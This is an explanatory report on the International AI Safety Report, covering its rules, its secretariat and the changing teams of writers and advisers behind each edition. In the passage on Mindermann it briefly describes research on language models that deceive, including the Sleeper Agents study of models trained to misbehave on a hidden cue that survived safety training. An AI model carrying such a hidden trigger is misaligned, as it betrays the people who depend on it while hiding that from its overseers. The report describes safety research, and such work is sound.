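# The writing team behind the International AI Safety Report

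## What is the International AI Safety Report, and who decides what it says?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the science on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It describes what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. Independent researchers draft the text, a panel of government nominees comments on it, and a staff split between Britain and Canada runs the project.

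The project began at the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its founding document, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), is a one-page statement dated 2 November in which 29 countries and the European Union agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the most advanced AI models. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the work and promised to set up a secretariat. AI academics would support him, and a panel of representatives from the participating countries would advise him. The report would summarise existing research instead of producing new findings, and it would not recommend policies or regulations.

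That last rule affects how Bengio speaks in public. In an interview for the launch of the 2026 edition, he argued that countries have a rational interest in reaching an international agreement on AI, and Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) noted that he was speaking as a researcher, not as Chair. Later that month, at the AI summit in New Delhi, he suggested relaxing the rule slightly. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), he suggested that the report add policy options and the likely consequences of each, without choosing among them.

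Five publications have come out so far:

| Edition | Published | Summit | Experts credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 | 75 |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | Paris, February 2025 | 96 |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | – | – |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | – | – |
| 2026 report | 3 February 2026 | New Delhi, February 2026 | over 100 |

The contributor totals in the last column for *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (75; Bengio, 2024) and *International AI Safety Report* (96; Bengio, 2025) include panel members and senior advisers, whose job is to comment rather than draft. For the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) credit over 100 experts and say the writing team had "over 30 members".

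The Key Updates are short reports published between full editions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that the updates are needed because AI moves "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) gives the date of the second one.

The report's title has changed several times, which can confuse anyone searching for the early documents. The Bletchley statement used the name "State of the Science" Report. In February 2024 the British government renamed it the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. The interim report's cover reordered the words, and the first full report introduced the present name.

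### The rules of February 2024

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), dated 1 February 2024, sets out the rules in 33 numbered paragraphs of "principles and procedures". A UK government press release from the same day, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, as an inspiration. The Chair and the advisory panel agreed to the rules, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

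The Chair holds most of the power. He has "ultimate responsibility" for each report and makes the final decision on its scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, including the wording of the published version. Control of scope is a substantial power. After what Bengio called extensive consultation, he and his colleagues limited the 2026 report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This excluded bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had addressed.

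The principles set some limits on how the Chair should use this authority. Contributors should represent a breadth of views, and the report should be open about its sources and about contributors' interests. It should state where experts agree and explain where and why they don't. Sources must be of high quality but need not be peer-reviewed, because the field moves too fast for that. The principles don't assign anyone to enforce these rules, and they include no way to appeal the Chair's decisions and no procedure for choosing or removing a Chair. Britain picked Bengio in 2023 and announced in January 2025 that he would continue for that year.

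The Chair appoints the writers "from a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise". The Chair also appoints senior advisers, established experts who give the writers direction, advice and support. The UK government rules require all their names to be published and give them shared credit, but the Crown owns the copyright. There is no quota by country, no fixed term and no duty to advertise the positions. Titles such as scientific lead, lead writer and chapter lead appear in the published lists of contributors but not in the rules, so their holders presumably have whatever authority the Chair gives them.

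The reports describe the division of power a little differently. All three main editions state that the independent experts writing the report, led by the Chair, together had full discretion over its content. They also assign ultimate responsibility to the Chair. These statements are consistent if "discretion" means freedom from control by people outside the team. Within the team, a writer who disagrees with Bengio about a sentence has no formal recourse, because the dispute procedure covers only members of the advisory panel.

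Governments take part through that panel, the Expert Advisory Panel. Under the 2024 rules, each participating government nominates one representative. Including the European Union's nominee, that made 31 people, and the United Nations added one more. By January 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, also had a seat. The panel must meet at least twice while each report is being developed, with the Chair presiding, and its membership is reviewed after every summit. It advises the Chair and comments on drafts. For the interim report, Bengio wrote in his foreword, members commented first on the scope and later on the full draft. The 2026 report describes their contribution as "technical feedback only".

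### What happens to a disputed sentence

Suppose a draft contains the sentence "Evidence for this risk is growing", and a panel member nominated by a government thinks the evidence is too weak to support it. The member raises the objection at a panel meeting or in comments on the draft. The secretariat collects it with everyone else's comments and coordinates the edits.

Bengio and the secretariat then have to work towards consensus among the panel members. Under the principles, a report should acknowledge disagreement among experts, so the writers can replace the unqualified claim with an account of who finds the evidence convincing, who doesn't, and why.

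If the panel's meetings end without consensus, the Chair decides the substance. He may soften, cut or keep the disputed sentence. The panel then receives a near-final version of the report. A member who still objects can have the differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

A panel member who objects to a sentence can have the disagreement shown in the report, and the interim report has a section headed "Differing views" for this purpose. But the rules don't give the member, or the government that nominated them, any power to strike out the sentence, put it to a vote or hold up publication. A Chair who wants the report to look like common ground among 30 countries has some reason to avoid filling such a section, so the panel probably has more influence over the wording than its formal powers give it.

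The 2026 report went through more stages of review than the 2024 rules describe. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of civil society and of industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers, their leads and the Chair considered the feedback and incorporated it "where appropriate". The 2024 rules give companies and civil society groups no role, and no right to have a dissent noted.

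It is unclear whether those rules still formally apply. By their own terms, they cover only the two iterations of the first report, the interim report and the January 2025 edition, and they call for a review and an update before any further reports. They appear on the UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), whose change log, as of October 2025, recorded only one revision since publication, a new list of panel members on 4 July 2025. No updated rules for the 2026 report have come to light, though they may exist, since the project has moved its publications to its own website. The 2026 report still describes the same basic arrangement of a responsible Chair, a writing team and an advisory panel, so the division of roles seems to have continued in practice.

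### The secretariat

The secretariat is the project's staff. The UK government rules make it responsible for delivering each report on time and to a high standard. Most of its duties are administrative. It handles the recruitment of writers, works with the governments concerned to form the advisory panel, convenes meetings, collates comments and coordinates edits.

Beyond its administrative duties, the secretariat should advise the Chair on who the writers ought to be and on making the text suitable for a policy audience. The Chair can ignore this advice. But although the staff make none of the important decisions, they are closely involved in them, because they suggest names for the writing group, organise the panel's objections and propose changes for readers in government.

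These people come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Mila, the Quebec AI Institute in Montreal. AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the British government body that tests advanced AI. Mila is Bengio's research institute. The staff therefore includes some of the Chair's colleagues and a larger group from the government that commissioned the work.

In May 2024 the interim report gave only one name, Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila, and listed the rest as a "UK Government Secretariat" at the AI Safety Institute. From January 2025 every edition has named its staff:

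| Edition | Named staff at AISI | Named staff at Mila |
|---|---|---|
| First full report, January 2025 | 8 | 2 |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | 9 | 5 |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | 8 | 5 |
| 2026 report, February 2026 | 9 | 5 |

The growth was mostly in Montreal, where Marc-Antoine Guérard, Claire Latendresse and Cassidy MacNeil joined Prud'homme and Jonathan Barry. On the British side, the headcount hardly changed, but most of the people did. Of the eight AISI staff listed in the first full report, Baran Acar, Ben Clifford, Rian Overy and Ben Snodin were no longer listed by October 2025. Claire Dennis was still listed then but not in February 2026. Lambrini Das, Freya Hempleman and Hannah Merchant are the only three of the original eight who remain in the 2026 report. The newcomers are Arianna Dini, Samuel Kenny, Patrick King, Jamie-Day Rawal, Jai Sood and Rose Woolhouse.

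Four people appear on all four lists: Hempleman and Merchant at AISI, and Barry and Prud'homme at Mila. Das is listed in both full reports and the October update but not in the November one, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Only Prud'homme is also named in the interim report. Hempleman, Merchant or Das may well have worked on it too, but the British entry in 2024 was anonymous, so it is impossible to tell. The lists also give no job titles, so they don't show what each person did.

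### The search for a permanent home

Britain presented its hosting as temporary. When the first full report came out, the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* promised that Britain would provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". It set no deadline, but said that talks in several forums, including the UN's Global Digital Compact and the international network of AI safety institutes, would inform the choice.

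No such home is known to have been announced since. A year later, the launch release from the International AI Safety Report (2026) still placed the secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute.

Before the British promise, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, had already argued against simply handing the report to the United Nations. It said the world needed two processes, one under the UN and a separate annual assessment of advanced AI risks, which independent scientists would lead from a permanent institutional home. The UN could in principle run both, Carnegie wrote, but putting them under one organisation risked making the scientists' report slower and less focused.

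That is roughly what has happened, except for the permanent home. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's first thematic brief. The panel has 40 members, and Bengio, who also helps lead the report, is one of its co-chairs. The two efforts remain separate. Bengio and colleagues gave the UN panel as one reason for narrowing the 2026 report, so that the two would complement each other.

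The summits that launch the main editions can't currently offer the report much of an institutional base. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (July 2026) criticised the series' continued reliance on informal governance and the summits' "ad hoc secretariat", and called for something more durable. Bengio, Prud'homme and Barry co-wrote the paper, so three people who run the report know the problem well.

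The Chair's future is about as uncertain as the secretariat's. The British announcement of January 2025 covered Yoshua Bengio's role only for that year, and he went on to chair the 2026 edition. At the Delhi summit, according to Digital Watch's transcript, he said he was "committed to continue supporting such reporting", which does not commit him to chairing the next edition.

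## Who wrote the 2024 interim report and the first full report?

Sören Mindermann, a machine-learning researcher, was the scientific lead for both reports, and Daniel Privitera, the head of a small policy organisation in Berlin, was the lead writer. Another 15 writers worked on the interim report of May 2024, and 28 on the first full report of January 2025.

### Sören Mindermann

Mindermann has degrees in mathematics and Future Planet Studies from Amsterdam and in machine learning from University College London. From 2019 to 2023 he was a doctoral student in computer science at Oxford. *Sören Mindermann*, a profile by his former research group, OATML, lists his supervisors as Yarin Gal, a machine-learning researcher in the group, and Allan Dafoe of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. Oxford and DeepMind, Google's AI company, jointly funded his studies.

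Much of his doctoral work was about COVID-19. OATML credits him and a fellow student, Jan Brauner, with leading a study of which government measures slowed the virus. In *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020) recorded when 41 countries introduced measures such as school closures between January and May 2020. Two of them entered every date independently to catch mistakes. Their statistical model related the measures in force on each day to the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects.

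Limiting gatherings to ten people cut that number by an estimated 42%, while stay-at-home orders cut it by only 13% on top of the other measures. The uncertainty ranges were wide (a 17% to 60% fall for gatherings, and from a 5% rise to a 31% fall for stay-at-home orders), so the team reran the analysis under 206 alternative sets of conditions, and the broad conclusions largely held. This was good preparation for the AI report, which also had to bring together patchy evidence for governments and be open about how uncertain it was. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the co-authors, later joined the AI report's writers.

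Mindermann's AI research ranged from faster training methods to dishonesty in language models. He helped build a lie detector that asks a model unrelated questions after a suspected lie and looks for a pattern in its yes-or-no answers. He was also one of many co-authors on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which researchers trained models to misbehave on a hidden cue and found that standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

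After Oxford, Mindermann became a postdoctoral researcher with Bengio at Mila. The two had already co-written *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), with Bengio as first author and Mindermann as last. In it, they and their colleagues warned that AI safety research was lagging and that governments lacked the institutions to prevent misuse and recklessness, and they set out a plan to address both problems. The final version came out in *Science* on 20 May 2024, two days before Bengio presented the interim report in Seoul. The report couldn't recommend policies, but its Chair and scientific lead were free to do so elsewhere, as they did in this paper.

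### Daniel Privitera and the KIRA Center

Privitera founded and runs the KIRA Center, whose name is short for "Centre for AI Risks and Impacts" in German. KIRA is a non-profit think tank that does research, holds workshops and tries to help politicians and the public understand modern AI. It also lobbies, and joined the German parliament's lobby register on 2 January 2024, two months after the Bletchley summit. Its entry there, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), is the best public account of its work.

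KIRA is very small, with between €170,001 and €180,000 in donations in 2025, about two-thirds of it from one donor, the GTR Foundation. It received no public grants above €10,000, and its lobbying took up the equivalent of 2.25 full-time staff. These figures are for the year after Privitera's two reports, so KIRA may have been larger or smaller while he worked on them.

KIRA's main cause at the time was the EU's AI Act. Early drafts of the law dealt only with AI built for narrow purposes, such as driver assistance. KIRA wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI as well, and to require the companies that supply such models, not just their users, to test them and be transparent about them. When EU negotiators agreed a text with duties of this kind in December 2023, KIRA urged the German government to vote for it. The lead writer therefore ran an organisation with firm views on how to regulate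 the report's subject, though the report itself makes no recommendations. Mindermann also expressed opinions about policy, posting in December 2024 that the EU's AI Office needed more people because it had 30 staff against Britain's 150.

Privitera took on a second job under Bengio. In September 2024 the European Commission named the people who would lead the drafting of a code of practice, a document to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with the Act. Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Privitera was one of his two vice-chairs. The announcement, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reposted, lists 13 chairs and vice-chairs across four groups. Five of them had contributed to the interim report: Bengio, Privitera, the writer Rishi Bommasani, the senior adviser Marietje Schaake and Nuria Oliver, Spain's member of the advisory panel. Work on the code began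 in October, while the writers were still finishing the first full report.

### How the two jobs differed

No job description is known for either post, so the difference between them has to be inferred from indirect evidence. The interim report's list of contributors places Privitera in the writing group, as its lead, and Mindermann above the group, under his own heading. The front matter of the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* gives both the scientific lead and the secretariat as contacts for questions about the content. On the day the report was published, Mindermann described his role as working under Bengio, with experts from around the world, "to assess scientific evidence on AI capabilities, risks, and mitigations".

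Mindermann was most likely responsible for getting the science right and Privitera for combining many people's drafts into a single document. Their careers fit this division, but the two jobs must have overlapped a good deal, because it is hard to edit a summary of evidence without judging the evidence.

In *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, Ali identifies Jonathan Barry, of the secretariat staff at Mila, as a project manager.

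Both leaders also answered to Bengio outside the report, Privitera on the EU code and Mindermann at Mila. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Sören Mindermann* (2025) confirms that Bengio supervised Mindermann there. This probably made cooperation easy, but it also gave the two people best placed to argue with the Chair about the text a second reason to stay on good terms with him. They gave up these posts after January 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that they advised him on planning the next edition.

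### The interim team

Bengio had about six months after the Bletchley summit to produce the interim report. The writers probably had much less time, because the rules for appointing them date from 1 February 2024 and the advisory panel needed time to read a full draft before publication in May. In his foreword, Bengio thanked the writers for their commitment "over the past few months" and accepted that a first attempt had no doubt missed some evidence and points of view.

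The interim report had 16 writers, including Privitera. Half of them worked at universities, including Stanford, ETH Zürich and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The rest worked at research institutes, think tanks and other organisations, such as the Alan Turing Institute in London, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Concordia AI. Each writer came from a different organisation, except for two who were both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

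The 26 senior advisers outnumbered the writers they guided. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published on his website, Bengio said that the advisers had "a wide diversity of views and backgrounds".

### How the team grew

All 15 of Privitera's fellow writers stayed for the first full report, and another 13 people joined them. Philip Fox, who has a doctorate in philosophy according to Tech Policy Press' *Philip Fox*, became the second writer from KIRA, a very small organisation. Anson Ho became the second from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and Tobin South the third from MIT. Other newcomers included Ben Garfinkel of Oxford, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, Emma Strubell of Carnegie Mellon and Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham.

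The full report is much longer than the interim report, reaching its conclusion on page 214 rather than page 83. The contributors reorganised the material to make it more useful to policymakers and added new topics, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The official total of 96 experts matches the published list of names:

| Role | Interim report | First full report |
|---|---|---|
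| Chair | 1 | 1 |
| Scientific lead | 1 | 1 |
| Lead writer | 1 | 1 |
| Other writers | 15 | 28 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | 33 |
| Sum of the names | 76 | 96 |
| Official total | 75 | 96 |

The interim report lists one more name than its official total of contributors. The total may leave out the Chair, or Kenya's panel member, whose place is listed as interim. The full report had 96 contributors, though some descriptions say 100 or more.

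The drafting team, made up of the two leaders and 28 writers, came to 30, less than a third of the 96.

The 96 do not include outside reviewers. The interim report thanks five British organisations and three individuals for their help. By January 2025 the list had grown to 19 civil society groups and 14 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI was not on it, though it reviewed the 2026 edition.

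The writers finished on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published, OpenAI released early results from its o3 model, which did far better than any earlier model on several difficult tests. In a signed note at the front of the report, Bengio wrote that the results suggested progress might stay fast or even speed up, and admitted that one of them was a breakthrough he had thought out of reach until recently. He asked readers to bear in mind that the risk assessments were written before these results came out.

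### Who drafted which sections

Neither report lists who wrote each section. The full report calls Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos a "generalist writer". No one else has that label, which is a small clue that most of the others stuck to their own subjects.

Employers' announcements identify some of the section leaders. The MIT Media Lab's notice about the *International AI Safety Report* credits South with leading two sections, one on the privacy risks of general-purpose AI and one on technical methods for protecting privacy. Although these sections are in different chapters, about 70 pages apart, the report's leaders gave both to one specialist instead of splitting the subject between a risk team and a solutions team. The notice also names Shayne Longpre as leader of the copyright section. Kapoor, at Princeton, led the section on open models, according to Ali.

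So four of the 24 sections have a known leader. Someone who "led" a section may also have had help from several colleagues.

Kapoor's section shows how much the choice of writer can matter, since another specialist might have started from a different question. The section drew on a workshop that Princeton held in September 2023, before the report existed. Kapoor argued for less attention to whether an open model can do something dangerous and more to its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing technology. His example was a class at MIT that used a language model to gather information for making a biological weapon. He told Ali that all of that information was also on Wikipedia. This way of thinking about open models is contested, because a model that assembles scattered facts and answers follow-up questions could help someone who would fail with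 only an encyclopedia.

**Shayne Longpre** was a writer on both reports. Longpre studies the data that developers use to train AI models, which is where most of the copyright disputes begin. The Media Lab credits Longpre with the copyright section of the full report. The interim report also had a section on copyright, but it is unclear who drafted it. Neither Longpre nor South was a writer on the 2026 report, which dropped copyright and privacy as topics.

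**Stephen Casper**, a doctoral student at MIT, also worked on both reports. Casper studies how to make models safer and how to test whether the protections work. This research includes a paper on machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget particular knowledge. In a summary on Mila's publications page *Sören Mindermann*, Casper and the other authors argue that unlearning can't fully solve the problem of dangerous knowledge. The same facts in biology or computer security may have good and bad uses, and a model can sometimes combine harmless pieces of information into something harmful.

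It is unknown which sections Casper drafted in 2024 and 2025. For the 2026 edition, *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), a podcast announcement from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits Casper with the section on technical safeguards. Casper's earlier work was plausibly on the same subject, and both earlier reports have several sections it could have been.

Casper has kept working with people from the first team. In 2025 Casper and Mindermann were two of the five writing coordinators for the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities for AI safety that builds on the report. They also wrote a paper with Longpre, Seger and Bommasani on the risks of open-weight models. It sets out 16 unsolved technical problems, according to the research organisation FAR.AI's page *Sören Mindermann*, and calls for more openness about research methods as well as models.

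**Tamay Besiroglu**'s contribution is the least clear of the three. Both reports list Besiroglu under Epoch AI, and the interim report has a section on recent trends in computing power, data and algorithms, which is Epoch AI's field. But no source connects Besiroglu to that section or any other. Epoch AI is also one of the sources for the chart of test scores in Bengio's note about o3. Besiroglu is not among the writers of the 2026 report, although Ho is.

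### What the senior advisers added

The published record doesn't show how much each senior adviser did to guide the writers and review their drafts. Ali's article describes the subject and argument of Kapoor's section, but mentions two senior advisers at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Edward Felten, only as contributors. Some advisers may have marked up whole chapters, and others may have sent a few comments.

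Of the 26 advisers on the interim report, 25 were still advising in January 2025. The exception was Paul Christiano, who had taken a job at the US AI Safety Institute. Seven people joined, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu.

Some advisers, such as Hinton and Narayanan, had very different outlooks. Hinton, like Bengio, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Narayanan wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about the risks of AI and the hype around it, with Kapoor, who complained to Ali that the safety debate had moved away from evidence and towards "speculation and existential risks". Kapoor thought including both sides was the point of the project, and praised the report for finding common ground among experts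 with "wildly different opinions" and for showing where they still disagreed.

Hinton's side had closer personal ties to the leadership. He and four other advisers (Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang) co-wrote the paper on extreme risks with Bengio and Mindermann. These five were a prominent minority of the 32 advisers in January 2025.

Other advisers were included for their knowledge of other fields. Acemoglu is an economist, as is Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the International Monetary Fund, and both reports cover the effect of AI on jobs. Schaake spent ten years as a member of the European Parliament. The advisers did not have to agree with the result. Both reports carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups, and the contributors write that they "continue to disagree on several questions,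 minor and major".

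## Who has written the updates and the 2026 report?

Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl have led the writing since 2025. Under them, the team produced the two Key Updates in autumn 2025 and then the 2026 report, which had 33 writers. Twenty of the 33, including both leaders, had not written for either earlier edition.

### The handover

Privitera and Mindermann left gradually. They advised the Chair from February to July 2025, while the team planned the next edition, and were consultants from July. Bengio and colleagues list them separately from the 33 writers.

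The Key Updates describe their role differently. Both list Privitera and Mindermann in the writing group, each as "Interim Lead 2026". The descriptions are compatible if the two men ran the planning until their successors arrived. In that case, they probably had a say in the biggest decision about the new edition, which was to narrow its scope.

Clare and Prunkl's names first appear in the October update. They were most likely appointed in July, because the old leaders became consultants then, but no announcement is known. The post of scientific lead ended with the handover. Clare and Prunkl have the same title, and how they divided the work is unknown.

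The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists 92 authors, still including Privitera and Mindermann, whose names come last. That total matches the sum of the Chair, the 33 writers, the two former leaders, 24 senior advisers and 32 panel members. The "over 100 experts" whom Bengio credits must therefore include some people who are not authors, such as outside reviewers.

### Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl

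Clare's background is in international politics and research management. *Stephen Clare*, an undated staff profile from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says that Clare oversees the centre's research processes and programmes. The 2026 report lists Clare as independent, so the GovAI job may have come before or after the drafting. Clare previously studied conflict risks and the geopolitics of AI at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and has a master's degree in natural resource sciences from McGill University.

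In *Stephen Clare*, an online profile from the Canadian job, Clare describes supporting the creation of international institutions to manage advanced AI. Clare also worked with the philosopher Will MacAskill on *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's book about our responsibilities to future generations. In October 2023, Clare published a post called "Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics". Like Privitera, Clare had taken part in debates about AI policy before leading a report that is not allowed to make policy recommendations.

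Prunkl studied physics before moving into philosophy. Utrecht University's page *Dr. Carina Prunkl* lists two physics degrees, a master's in the philosophy of physics and a doctorate in philosophy. Prunkl was an assistant professor of the ethics of technology at Utrecht, where the work included algorithmic fairness. By the time of the report, Prunkl was a researcher at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and a senior research fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Prunkl's home page, *About me*, lists agency, autonomy and human oversight as the main research interests, and describes current projects on the science of evaluating AI and on the use of AI in bureaucratic decisions.

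The 2026 report has a section on risks to human autonomy, a subject close to this research that had no section in the 2025 edition. Prunkl also discussed autonomy and de-skilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising, for about seven minutes on a Future of Life Institute podcast about the report, *Why AI Evaluation Science Can't Keep Up*. No known source names the person who proposed or drafted the section, so it is unclear whether Prunkl introduced the subject. The 2026 report also dropped the section on bias, which is close to Prunkl's earlier work on fairness.

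### The two Key Updates

The October update covered new AI capabilities and what they meant for several risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and the difficulty of overseeing AI systems. The November update covered what developers, researchers and governments were doing about the risks. Bengio said in AAP's press release *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* that the aim was to give decision-makers timely information before the full report came out in early 2026.

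Clare and Prunkl led both *International AI Safety Report* updates. The writing group had 16 members for the October update and 11 for the November update, including Privitera and Mindermann both times. Seven other people worked on both updates, and all seven went on to senior positions in the 2026 team, three as chapter leads and four as core writers. The updates may have been a trial for them, or Bengio may have already given them these jobs and the updates may simply have listed everyone together.

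Another seven people wrote for the October update but not the November one: Tiancheng Hu, Cameron Jones, Sam Manning, Vasilios Mavroudis, Charlotte Stix, Lucia Velasco and Nicole Wheeler. Stephen Casper and Jessica Newman wrote only for the November update. Its subject suited Casper, who wrote the 2026 report's section on technical safeguards. All nine also wrote for the full 2026 report. Including Clare and Prunkl, 18 of the report's 33 writers had worked on at least one update.

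The 2026 report also repeats the November update's finding that at least 12 AI companies had published safety frameworks. The update left out societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, but promised that the full report would cover it, and the full report has a section on it.

Fewer outsiders seem to have reviewed the updates than the full reports. The October update thanks five people for comments and the November one thanks three. Neither names any company or civil society group as a reviewer, although the Australian government credits four Australian organisations with contributing to the November update.

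### A team with more layers

The contributor page of the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* has 28 writers in a single list below the two leaders. The 2026 page has four levels:

| | First full report, 2025 | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 1 scientific lead, 1 lead writer | 2 lead writers |
| Chapter leads | – | 3 |
| Core writers | – | 4 |
| Writing group | 28 | 24 |
| **Drafting team** | **30** | **33** |
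| Senior advisers | 32 | 24 |
| Sections | 24 | 16 |
| Conclusion starts on page | 214 | 146 |

The chapter leads were Maksym Andriushchenko of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (a German AI research institute), Ben Bucknall of Oxford, and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI (a French non-profit that works on AI risk management). The 2026 report has three chapters, which cover the background to general-purpose AI, its risks and how to manage them. Presumably each lead led one, but the contributor page doesn't match names to chapters.

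The core writers were Shalaleh Rismani of Mila, Conor McGlynn of Harvard, Nestor Maslej of Stanford and Philip Fox of Privitera's think tank, KIRA. The report doesn't define "core writer", but the term suggests someone who worked across many sections, while the 24 members of the writing group were probably responsible for particular ones.

The first edition's writing team was probably more hierarchical than its contributor page suggests. Mila's *Call for applications*, an advertisement for writers, says that a writer would draft one or more sections of one to ten pages, including a balanced review of the research, and ask experts for feedback. The writer would then revise the draft in response to comments from the international panel and others. "Central writers" would edit the result, and the section's writer would check it again.

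Mila expected this to take only one or two weeks of full-time work, which would have left the central writers to do much of the work of turning the sections into a coherent report. If section writers in 2026 had a similar job, the nine people above them probably shaped the text much more than their share of the names suggests. Of those nine, only Fox had been in the 2025 writing group.

Many outsiders reviewed the 2026 report. The acknowledgements list 71 "informal reviewers", including the economist David Autor and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. These are presumably the specialists who commented on early drafts. Thirty civil society organisations and 18 companies reviewed the combined draft.

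Some of the organisations listed as reviewers of the draft also employed people who wrote it: SaferAI, the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Different staff may have done the writing and the reviewing.

### Who stayed and who left

Thirteen of the 33 writers had been in the 2025 writing group: Rishi Bommasani, Casper, Fox, Anson Ho, Sayash Kapoor, Manning, Mavroudis, Newman, Kwan Yee Ng, Girish Sastry, Elizabeth Seger, Velasco and Wheeler. Only Bommasani, Casper, Mavroudis and Ng had also worked on Bengio's interim report, so they are the only people to have written for all three main editions.

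The longest-serving writers were the most likely to leave. Eleven of the 15 who worked under Privitera on both early reports had left by 2026, including Tamay Besiroglu and Shayne Longpre, compared with only four of the 13 who joined for the first full report. The reasons are not known. The writers may have been tired after two reports in quick succession, or the new leadership may have chosen its own people.

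Three of those who left, Ben Garfinkel, Theodora Skeadas and Tobin South, returned as informal reviewers of the 2026 report. South had also commented on the November update.

The senior advisers changed much less. Nine of the 32 left after the first full report, but the only newcomer among the 24 advisers in 2026 was Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon. Most advisers therefore had more experience of the project than the writers they guided.

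### What the narrower scope left out

In his foreword, Bengio defended the narrower focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, arguing that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. He and his colleagues also cited the Bletchley Declaration, the governments' statement from the 2023 summit, which singled out frontier risks such as misuse and loss of control. But the declaration also recognised wider concerns, including fairness and privacy, so it could have supported a broader report.

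Seven of the 24 sections in the 2025 edition have no counterpart in 2026. Those seven took up more than 40 pages. The report names bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as dropped subjects, but it also dropped the sections on market concentration, the global divide in AI research, and technical methods for protecting privacy.

The definition doesn't fully explain which subjects stayed. Bengio and colleagues write that some emerging risks are already causing documented harm, but their report also covers fraud and fake intimate images, which are not new, and has a section on jobs. Disputes over copyright and AI's electricity use also grow with the most advanced models, so a different Chair could have kept those subjects under much the same definition.

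Several specialists left when the report dropped their subjects, including Longpre (copyright) and South (privacy). Emma Strubell, known for research on language models' energy use, and Deborah Raji, known for exposing bias in facial recognition, were not writers in 2026. It is unclear whether either of them drafted the sections on those subjects.

The change of scope can't account for all the departures. Besiroglu left even though the report still covers trends in computing power and AI progress, which Epoch AI studies. Florian Tramèr, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, left even though security remained a major topic.

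Besides the new sections on autonomy and resilience, the team added more specific scenarios for AI's development up to 2030. The scenarios use research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events.

### Bengio's second panel

Bengio co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with Maria Ressa, a journalist who co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, its members come from all five UN regions and from universities, companies, civil society and government.

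The UN panel's members produced their first report themselves, while the government nominees on the International AI Safety Report only comment on drafts. The panel's members came from 37 countries and, according to Mila, served in a personal capacity. Like the International AI Safety Report, their report makes no policy recommendations.

That preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, shortly before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists its seven subject areas, which include environmental effects, human rights, democracy and child safety. So the UN panel covers at least some of the topics that Bengio's team dropped.

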